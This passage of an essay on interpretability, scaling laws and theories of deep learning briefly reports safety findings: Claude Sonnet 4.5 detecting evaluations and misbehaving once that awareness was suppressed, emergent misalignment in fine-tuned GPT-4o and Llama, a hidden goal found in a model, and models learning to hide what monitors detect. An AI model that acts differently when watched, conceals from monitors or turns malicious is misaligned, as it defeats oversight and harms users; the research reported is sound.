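The small part accounts for most of the effect on these questions, but other tasks hardly depend on it. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was in the activations before the swap in both cases, so finding a word there does not prove that the model is using it for the task.

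The token directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in a layer's activations. They cover only concepts that have a single token, and the results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 types of question worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps worked least often for numbers.

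Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are secret, but Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues tried them on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. His report appears alongside the comments of Dehaene and colleagues. The experiments on several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes or because Qwen is weaker. On the two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so that test gave little evidence that Qwen answers in separate steps.

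Nanda finds the overall evidence for a shared working memory convincing, but points out that the method identifies variables rather than algorithms. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represents 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. This shows the order of the steps, but not how the network doubles 21.

### What the methods miss

Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them makes the model worse, and the size of the drop roughly measures how much the autoencoder misses. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations they reconstructed, but what the rest does is unknown. In an attribution graph, the missing part appears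 as unexplained error terms.

The known mechanisms also cover very few behaviours, mostly on short prompts. In 2025 Anthropic said a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent that writes software may read thousands of times as much text and also run tools. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that most existing techniques struggle with such behaviour.

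Spare heads compensate for ablated ones in GPT-2 small, and in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-weight model. That model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing the spare heads because it favors networks with backups. Ablations that change little are therefore inconclusive in larger models too.

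Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Gao and colleagues treat individual neurons and channels as the basic parts. An autoencoder's features are whichever directions give a sparse reconstruction, while Gurnee and colleagues start from directions that correspond to tokens. Even the same method can find different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model with different random seeds, and only about 30 per cent of the features were shared. Gao and colleagues add that some features carry information in their strength, as the bracket signal does, so a name based only on when a feature is active leaves part of it unexplained.

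Researchers usually name a feature based on their impression of a few examples. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to represent one concept in sentences from one collection and a different concept in sentences from another. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models, so a feature can evidently look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing.

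### The dispute over aims

These shortfalls led Google DeepMind's team to give up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would translate any activation into readable concepts. The team predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than those built on raw activations, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget selected knowledge. They were useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. When researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to study, collecting examples of it worked better.

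The Google DeepMind team now prefers to start from a practical problem and use the simplest method that works. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognizing that it was being tested. Researchers computed a direction for this recognition from the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of tests. Autoencoders did no better, and the team concludes that partial understanding was enough.

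It was enough for that purpose, just as surgeons could use ether without knowing how it worked. It explains little about how the model recognizes a test, and Google DeepMind admits that side effects of such an intervention are hard to rule out.

Leo Gao, the first author of the work on sparse networks, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that experiments on outward behaviour yield only a little information at a time, like printing a few values from a program, while examining the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future systems will probably differ from present ones, and that people who know why a method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

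Gao also thinks his side can measure its progress. A strict test of a feature's explanation is to have someone predict the feature's activations from the explanation alone, then put the predictions into the network and see whether it still performs as well. For circuits he proposes causal scrubbing. But he says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. To Gao this shows plenty of room to improve. By his account, though, no current explanation of a language model would pass the strongest tests, and researchers cannot tell from a score of zero whether they are getting closer.

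The two sides differ partly because they want different things. Google DeepMind's team wants advanced AI to turn out well and its research to pay off within about ten years. It acknowledges that some of its advice matters less to people seeking scientific understanding, which the four-part standard requires. One commenter on Gao's essay calls full understanding unattainable but supports most of the research aimed at it. Another worries that developers who train models against a simple warning signal will teach them to hide what the signal detects, and thinks deeper understanding would be more robust.

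Google DeepMind and Gao and colleagues disagree less about method than it seems. Google DeepMind wants researchers to test an explanation by deriving new predictions from it, and suggests using inputs designed to make the model fail. Gao and colleagues did this with the long lists. Google DeepMind's remaining objection is cost, because it sees no sign that inherently readable networks will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

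Gao conceded in his essay that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse network were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports Gao's programme, though it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train sparse networks.

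Gurnee and colleagues' method takes little compute. Nanda's team computed a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight processors, and Nanda wants to use the method on Google's Gemini models. He expects it to suggest explanations that investigators would not have thought of, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

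## Scaling laws and the search for a theory of deep learning

Researchers who look for mechanisms inside networks have to start again with each new model. But engineers can forecast a model's loss before they train it. They fit a formula to the losses of small networks and extend it to a large one, and developers use these forecasts to plan very expensive training runs.

Such a forecast needs no theory. Astronomers used Kepler's laws to work out the positions of the planets for decades before Newton derived those laws from gravity. They could predict where Mars would be, but could not explain why it moved as it did. Machine-learning researchers call their own formulas scaling laws, and no one has yet derived these from a deeper theory.

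### Forecasting a network's loss

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with up to 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Some loss, E, would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The term with N is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the term with D is the extra loss from too little data. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

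The five numbers E, A, a, B and b have to come from measurements. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated them as 1.8172, 482.01, 0.3478, 2085.43 and 0.3658. The formula owes its popular name to Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, over four times as many as the largest network behind the fit. The formula gives:

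extra loss from limited weights = 482.01 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.081

extra loss from limited data = 2085.43 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

At that loss, the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 14 per cent. According to the formula, even a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited data would reach only about 16 per cent.

Engineers also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between weights and tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so doubling the weights takes as much computation as doubling the tokens. For Chinchilla, either change would lower the loss by about 0.017, so DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per weight was close to the best use of its computers.

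### Refitting the Chinchilla law

Hoffmann's team had published different values, which led to different recommendations. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organization Epoch AI, wanted to check the values but did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper. They read each model's size and computation from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour, then repeated the fit. The last four rows of the table apply each set of values to a model of Chinchilla's size.

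| | Hoffmann's team | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Gain from doubling the weights | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Gain from doubling the tokens | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

The original values make extra data look much more useful than extra weights, which would mean that DeepMind should have trained a smaller network on more text. That contradicts the ratio of 20 that the team had found by two other methods and used for Chinchilla, whereas the new values are consistent with it.

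Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The paper's main text rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large for a typical data set. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look too small to pursue. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the paper gave a strangely narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent for the best network size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

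The refit changed the law but not the practical advice, which has held up in other checks too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the sizes listed for the models don't match their published dimensions. They calculated the number of weights in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2 per cent, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Adding a constant to every model's size had a larger effect. It distorts small models more than large ones, so the best ratio drifted as the compute budget grew. Researchers can make this error by forgetting to count the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Disagreement about whether to count that table helps explain why an earlier scaling law, published by OpenAI in 2020, recommended larger networks and less data.

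Forecasts far beyond the data are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the law to four published sets of training runs in the usual way. They then searched for other values of the five numbers that fitted each set at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest budget in the data. The highest and lowest forecasts of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread comes from careless fitting, since the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But careful fitting doesn't always remove it. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum disagreed by a factor of about 75.

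A developer who knew the right formula in advance, or at least its exponents, would not have this problem, but only a theory could supply them.

### Why nobody can calculate the exponents in advance

Several explanations predict that loss should follow a power law, in which one quantity falls in proportion to some power of another. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, and that a network with room for K skills learns the K most common ones. The frequencies of the skills it lacks then add up to roughly 2/√K, so a network with room for four times as many skills has half the extra loss. Other theorists derive power laws from the geometry of the data or from the way networks pack many concepts into few neurons. Since all these accounts predict a power law, observing one doesn't show which account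 is right, and a theory would also have to predict the exponent.

Many of these explanations assume that the data already contain a power law, as text does in the frequencies of its words. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether this assumption is necessary. They linked about 8,000 points at random with 50,000 connections, recorded long random walks from point to point, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. Neither the network of connections nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed a power law as the researchers added weights or data. When they varied the amount of data, a power law fit the loss with about 24 times less error than the best exponential curve.

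This result is a little less surprising than it sounds. A program that only counted how often each point follows another would also have an extra loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/D, because sampling error shrinks at that rate. The transformers' loss shrank more slowly, with an average exponent of 0.75, and this exponent needs explaining.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary web text and on text generated by a series of increasingly simple language models. As the text became simpler, the exponent for weights changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. An exponent measured on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another. They add that the Chinchilla formula has no strong theoretical basis and often fits worse than separate curves for weights and data.

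The best attempt so far to calculate an exponent from the text alone is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. It applies when data, and not the size of the network, limits performance:

1. Words that are further apart in a text tell a reader less about each other. At a distance of n tokens, the correlation falls roughly as 1/n^β.
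2. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces false correlations of a size proportional to 1/√D. A network can learn to use a real correlation only if it is larger than these.
3. The greatest distance at which the network can use earlier words therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
4. Seeing more of the earlier text makes the next token easier to predict. With n earlier tokens, the uncertainty above its minimum is proportional to 1/n^γ.
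5. Putting the last two steps together, the extra loss falls as 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

For example, if β is 1 and γ is 0.3, a hundred times as much text makes the false correlations ten times smaller, so the network can use text from ten times as far back. Its extra loss then falls by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories written by language models and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used these values and their measurements of β to predict the exponents of networks trained from scratch on each collection, without adjusting any number to fit the results. The predictions agreed well with the measured losses.

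The result is narrower than a general theory of scaling. It does not cover how loss depends on the number of weights, and the two text collections are small and uniform compared with the web pages, books and code that large developers use. To measure γ, the team had to train networks on the text first, because counting every possible sequence of words is impossible. The derivation also assumes that the network quickly learns to make good use of the words within its range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

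Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They welcome this work but say that no existing framework reliably predicts the exponents across realistic settings. The exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimizer as well as the text. An engineer who wants the exponent for a new mixture of data still has to train a series of small networks and measure it.

### From loss to particular tasks

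People who use a model care less about its loss than about whether it can answer a medical question or fix a program. A common way to predict a model's score on a task is to forecast its loss L, then convert that into a score. In the easiest cases, the score is close to a linear function of e^L, so a few small models are enough to fit the line.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes. Scores improved smoothly enough to be forecast with a scaling law on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then suddenly rose.

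A sudden rise in a model's score can result from the scoring method. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number, and an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right half the time, it answers about 0.1 per cent of the questions correctly. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit, the score is 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 60 per cent. The skill improves steadily while the score seems to jump. Giving credit for each correct digit would make performance easier to forecast, but for some tasks researchers have found no scoring method that removes the jump.

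Even a smooth trend may not carry over to another experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and a second team had both used. On a test of common-sense questions, results for the second team's models followed a clean line, whereas results for Gadre's changed direction. The teams used different architectures and ways of presenting the questions, and Gadre's team offered fewer answer choices. On a reading test, the second team's models showed no trend, but only because their losses were too similar to reveal one. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look more regular with a wider range of models or a less noisy test.

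The text used to measure the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text and tested on questions about short passages. Which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

This suggests that loss is a good guide only when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a supporting result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Among models trained on the same data, those with equal loss had similar abilities, even if they differed in size, settings, architecture or the way they divided text into tokens. This result can help developers compare sizes of one model. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to change the data, and developers can't use it to predict which abilities will appear at a lower loss that no model has reached yet.

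### Emergent misalignment

Post-training can change a model's behaviour in ways that forecasts of its loss don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. They expected the model to write insecure code, but on questions unrelated to code it also sometimes recommended crimes, gave harmful advice and said that AI should rule over people. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

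The effect depended on more than the code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become hostile in other contexts, even though the assistant's code was just as insecure. One natural reading is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who deceives people.

Other kinds of bad advice can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adding an honesty direction from the original model to the fine-tuned model's activations lowered the rate to between 21 and 24 per cent, depending on the method.

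The loss on the fine-tuning examples did not reveal whether the model had become generally malicious, because it measures only how well the model imitates those examples. A model that had learned only to write bad code could have an equally low loss. A scaling law for fine-tuning could therefore predict the loss correctly without distinguishing between the two models.

Researchers have since found some regularities in emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the effect is strong on some questions and weak on others. They could partly predict a fine-tuned model's score on a question from the activations that question produced before fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. These findings may help developers decide which questions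 to test. But they came after the effect had already surprised researchers, and nobody had derived the effect from the way networks learn.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think the missing theory will resemble a branch of physics, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. It would describe how gradients move a network's weights, as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. The theory would describe averages and totals, such as the loss, much as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

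They want the theory to have seven qualities. It should start from the basic equations of training (fundamental), contain exact quantitative claims (mathematical) and pass simple, repeatable experimental tests (predictive). It should cover training, the network's internal representations and its final weights (comprehensive), and be simple enough to give insight (intuitive). It should also help engineers, for example by reducing trial and error over settings and data (useful), and have clearly stated limits (humble). No existing theory has all seven. The demand for insight resembles de Regt's demand for intelligible theories.

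The argument that such a theory is coming rests on five lines of research:

1. Theorists can solve simplified networks exactly.
2. Other networks become simpler when theorists imagine them to be infinitely wide or deep.
3. Simple formulas describe overall quantities such as the loss, though most of these formulas still lack a derivation.
4. Theorists can work out how some training settings affect the result and how to adjust one when another changes. If engineers double both the learning rate and the number of examples per update in plain gradient descent, for instance, training often takes nearly the same course.
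5. Different networks behave alike. In one experiment, image generators with different architectures produced almost identical pictures from the same random input.

The simplest solvable network has two weights in a row and no nonlinear step. It multiplies its input by u and then by v, and must learn to make uv equal a target s. The loss is ½(s − uv)², and its gradient with respect to u is −(s − uv)v. If both weights start at the same small value, uv is almost zero, so each update multiplies both weights by about 1 + (learning rate × s). With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights take about 230 steps to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 when s is 1, and about half as many when s is 2.

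Under suitable starting conditions, a larger network of this type behaves like many such pairs side by side, one for each pattern in the data. It learns the patterns in order, from strongest to weakest. Networks with nonlinear steps also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is evidence that the simplified case reflects something general. But a network without nonlinear steps can only compute a linear function of its input, so it is a poor model of a system that writes programs.

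The evidence that different networks behave similarly also needs careful interpretation. Several studies found that large models represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different data or when one is trained on pictures and another on text. Simon and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

### The stability threshold

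Engineers have long known that training fails if the learning rate is too high. On the simplest possible loss, it takes only school algebra to work out where the limit is. Let the loss depend on a single weight w:

L = ½ × c × w²

The number c is the curvature, which measures how steeply the sides of the valley rise. The gradient is c × w, so with learning rate η (the Greek letter eta), a step of gradient descent gives

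new w = w − η × c × w = (1 − ηc) × w

Each step multiplies w by the same factor. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηc to be less than 2:

c < 2 ÷ η

With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and halves its distance from it. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so each step moves the weight to the other side and 10% further away. After 50 steps, the weight is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

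A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in several networks trained to classify small pictures, the sharpness rose until it reached the stability limit of 2/η, then hovered at or just above it. The loss fluctuated over short periods but still fell over long ones.

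Training above the limit would fail on the simple valley, but real networks avoid this because their curvature is not constant. For example, if the loss for two weights, x and y, is ½ × y × x², the curvature in the x direction is y. The gradient for y is ½ × x², which is positive whenever x is away from zero, so every swing of x pushes y down. With a learning rate of 0.1, training that starts at x = 1 and y = 21 is just above the limit. The swings of x grow to about 1.8 over ten steps, but by then y has fallen to 19.9, so the swings start to shrink.

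In a real network, training also tends to increase the sharpness, so the two effects balance near 2/η. Alex Damian and colleagues generalized this account in 2022. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, and explained why with a proof that covers a large region of starting points.

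This explanation does well on Woodward's test because it lets engineers predict the effect of a change. For example, doubling the learning rate should halve the sharpness at which training settles. Cohen and colleagues went further in 2025 and predicted the average path of the weights in realistic networks by adding a curvature penalty to a smooth version of gradient descent.

Those results mostly concern gradient descent on the whole training set at once, which almost nobody uses for large models. Theorists have only partly extended them to small batches and to optimizers such as Adam. The threshold explains how training avoids diverging, but not why the trained network performs well. There is also no quantitative account of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks or how it affects performance on new data.

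### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Learning mechanics has been most useful to engineers in choosing the learning rate. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, that is, as each layer handles longer lists of numbers. A developer can try dozens of learning rates on a small network, but doing so on the final one would take too much computation.

Consider one number in a layer, which is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so the products partly cancel, and engineers choose a starting size that keeps the sum near 1 for any width. Training removes this cancellation, because it moves every weight in the direction that changes the sum in the desired way, and the changes add up. The optimizer Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. If the inputs are about 1 in size, a single step can therefore change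 the sum by

change ≈ n × learning rate

With a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 0.26. At a width of 4,096 it is about 4.1, sixteen times as large, and training is likely to go wrong. Dividing the learning rate by 16 restores the original change.

This is the main idea behind the maximal update parameterization, or muP, which gives similar rules for the other layers and for the starting weights. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it by asking what happens as the width grows without limit. They found only two kinds of sensible behaviour, depending on how engineers scale the settings. In one, the activations hardly change during training, so the network never learns new features, while in the other, which muP produces, they keep changing by a useful amount at every width.

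Engineers can therefore tune a narrow network and use the same basic learning rate for a wide one, applying the rules to adjust for width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes tests of this method on translation, language modelling and image classification. In one, Yang and colleagues tuned a network with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger network outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used only 7 per cent as much compute as training the larger network.

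The theory doesn't fully account for this success. It describes networks that become infinitely wide while the amount of data stays fixed, but developers train networks whose width is tiny compared with the number of training tokens. Simon and colleagues point to early evidence that the few quantities determining the best settings stop changing once networks reach a fairly modest width.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) raises a more serious difficulty. In the usual version of AdamW, weight decay shrinks the weights at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting, so dividing the learning rate by 16 also makes the decay 16 times weaker. With this version, the best learning rate did not carry over well in longer training runs. It did carry over when the decay was independent of the learning rate. The experiments indicate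 that independent decay overrides muP's adjustment later in training and keeps feature learning stable.

So the method works, but partly for a reason the original theory left out. Anyone who followed the muP rules without knowing about weight decay could get good results in short tests and poor ones in the final run.

### The case against a theory

Many researchers doubt that this work will grow into a theory of deep learning. One reason is that decades of attempts have made little progress. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked several researchers why. Zachary Lipton, who had earlier criticized the field for confusing speculation with explanation, answered that theory had not yet caught up with the deep learning of 2014. Practitioners had since moved on to models that combine several training stages and data sources,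 which he thought would be even harder to analyse.

Lipton also thought that people overestimated how well they had understood earlier methods. Older methods such as linear models had tidy theories, but their success in difficult areas came from measurements that experts designed by hand, and nobody had a theory of how to choose these. Networks now learn this part themselves, so on his account deep learning moved something already mysterious into the algorithm.

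Simon and colleagues reply that the successful systems are recent, that many more researchers now work on them, and that experiments are cheap and quick. They add that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These are good reasons to continue, but they would also apply to a project that was going to fail. Results such as the stability threshold, which earlier theorists did not have, are stronger evidence.

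Two other contributors to the survey rejected the question. Andrew Gordon Wilson said the real problem was a failure to acknowledge theorists' progress. Preetum Nakkiran argued that without any understanding, engineers would have no idea what would happen if they added a single weight to a network. In fact, they have good intuitions about much larger changes, which he compared to the knowledge of people who built bridges before there was a theory of solid materials. The comparison fits scaling laws, but the bridge-builders' knowledge applied to bridges like those they had already built. Task scores and emergent misalignment show how soon engineers' intuitions can fail for new models.

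Sceptics also object that theorists study toy models, such as networks with two weights, which are far simpler than a chatbot. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of complete language models will take a long time, but they defend toy models by pointing to partial theories that engineers can already use, including muP and several new optimizers.

In a review posted in April 2026, a reviewer found these applications weak for a paper with such a confident title, and wrote that learning mechanics has mostly explained effects experimenters already knew. muP is the main exception, but engineers could have found its rules by experiment or derived them from a very simple model, and the engineers the reviewer had spoken to did not find the wider theory useful for language models. The complaint about known effects is not entirely fair to Cagnetta and colleagues, who calculated exponents without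 fitting them to the scaling curves. It is harder to answer the complaint about usefulness, because scaling laws, which have influenced practice more than anything else on the list, came from measurement and still lack a theory.

Another objection is that learning mechanics works at the wrong level. People want to know why a model lies or how it solves an equation, and an account of average loss and curvature doesn't cover either. Simon and colleagues accept this and compare learning mechanics to physics, the search for mechanisms inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. They place Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment in the last group. They hope learning mechanics will support the search for mechanisms as physics supports biology, for instance by defining a feature exactly or explaining how circuits form during training.

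The reviewer liked the comparison but thought it counted against the title. Even a complete learning mechanics would not identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so it would be a theory of only some important aspects of deep learning. At best it would explain why a training recipe succeeds, which is one of the standard's four parts.

Some critics think that theorists should be studying the data rather than the learner. A language model can generalize only because the text it learns from and the tasks people give it share some structure, and there is no good theory of that structure. In a discussion of the review, one commenter argued that the missing complexity must lie in the data, because even sophisticated theories of learning explain the best models so poorly. The reviewer answered that the learner matters too, since a rock can't generalize no matter how much data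 it is given. The experiments with random labels had already shown in 2016 that an explanation of generalization has to take into account what the network is asked to learn.

Simon and colleagues say the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of learning. Nakkiran pointed out in the survey that it is hard even to say what either would be about. A theory of deep learning should cover more than the architectures people use today, but if it covers every possible network, it has to cover every possible computer program. A theory of data has a similar problem, because "natural data" has no exact definition.

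The work of Cagnetta and colleagues is a small example of how the two kinds of theory might fit together. The exponent comes entirely from two properties of the text, which supports those who want a theory of data. But the formula holds only for a learner that quickly makes good use of the words within its range, and there is still no theory of which networks do this.

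## Whether people can understand a general system at all

Even with a finished theory of data and learning, people might be unable to say how a particular trained network works. Lillicrap and Kording thought that for highly capable networks this might never change. Their argument has five steps:

1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it, such as a few pages of code.
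2. A network that matches people across many tasks has to store a large part of what people know about the world.
3. Most of that knowledge consists of separate particulars, which nobody can shorten much without losing them.
4. The trained network therefore probably has no compact description, so people probably cannot understand it.
5. The architecture, objective and learning rule do fit in a few pages, so people can understand how the network came about.

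Lillicrap and Kording don't treat this as proven. They allow that someone may yet invent an intermediate language for describing trained networks briefly.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and Nim

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and Lillicrap and Kording write that instruction books for the game have largely failed. However many rules a player learns, the remaining rules still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

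By one estimate, a long game of Go has about 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, which gives 100⁸⁰⁰ or 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. A fact that excludes half of these games is almost worthless. A rule that excludes half of the choices at every move excludes far more games, but it still leaves 50⁸⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁵⁹.

A large number of possible games doesn't rule out a short strategy, though. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. In 1901, Charles Bouton published a perfect strategy, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, so the middle column has a single one. Taking two objects from the heap of 3 fixes this. The same rule works for heaps of any size, including heaps large enough to give Nim more possible games than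 Go.

Marr said that a program that seems to lack a compact theory might have one that nobody has found, and the same might be true of Go. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some networks are impossible to understand. That would be difficult, because Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a fixed set of axioms can't prove that a particular object's shortest exact description is longer than a certain limit, which depends on the axioms. A useful proof would need a narrower definition of a description.

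### Facts and the machinery that uses them

Lillicrap and Kording use what adults know about balloons as an example of incompressible knowledge. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, and people know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Language models also store many facts. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a network with 32 billion weights could store eight gigabytes.

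If a network uses one mechanism to recall facts about balloons, kites and spiders, people could understand the mechanism and treat the facts as data, as a librarian can understand a catalogue without having read the books. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar division between principles and data, but they put the principles in the training recipe. Experiments have so far given mixed evidence on whether a trained network also separates the two. The swap of "spider" for "ant" inside Claude suggests a shared look-up step, but similar swaps often failed on other types of question.

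The task of the 432-weight network in ARC's AlgZoo takes one sentence to describe, yet ARC could not fully explain the network. Training can produce a complicated solution even to a simple problem, so a complicated world isn't the only obstacle to understanding. This is a reason for pessimism that the compressibility argument doesn't cover.

Shrinking a network doesn't necessarily make it readable. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not easily reduce networks for recognizing everyday objects below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not read the reduced versions. Even networks that recognize handwritten digits were hard to translate into a readable form.

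### Descriptions that leave things out

Understanding plausibly needs a compact description, but that description doesn't have to reproduce the whole system. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule is. Simon and colleagues point out that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world.

Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison between a brain and a gas. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of experiences going back to birth. They accept that a rough model might help predict something like eye movements, but argue that a compact model could not do the complicated tasks a brain does.

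This is probably right, but the gas law doesn't do what a gas does either. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short program that does what a chatbot does, but much less reason to doubt that people can briefly describe one aspect of the chatbot. Scaling laws briefly describe the loss, and Gao and colleagues described how a small network closes brackets. It is hard to know whether a detail left out of such a description will matter for the next question.

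Some sceptics hold that faithful explanations must grow with the system until they are too complex to use. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks are human-made, closed and deterministic, and that biologists are not deterred from studying harder systems. That is a good reason to try. But biologists work with many partial accounts of a cell, so their example supports hope for partial understanding more than for a complete account.

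### Answering any question on request

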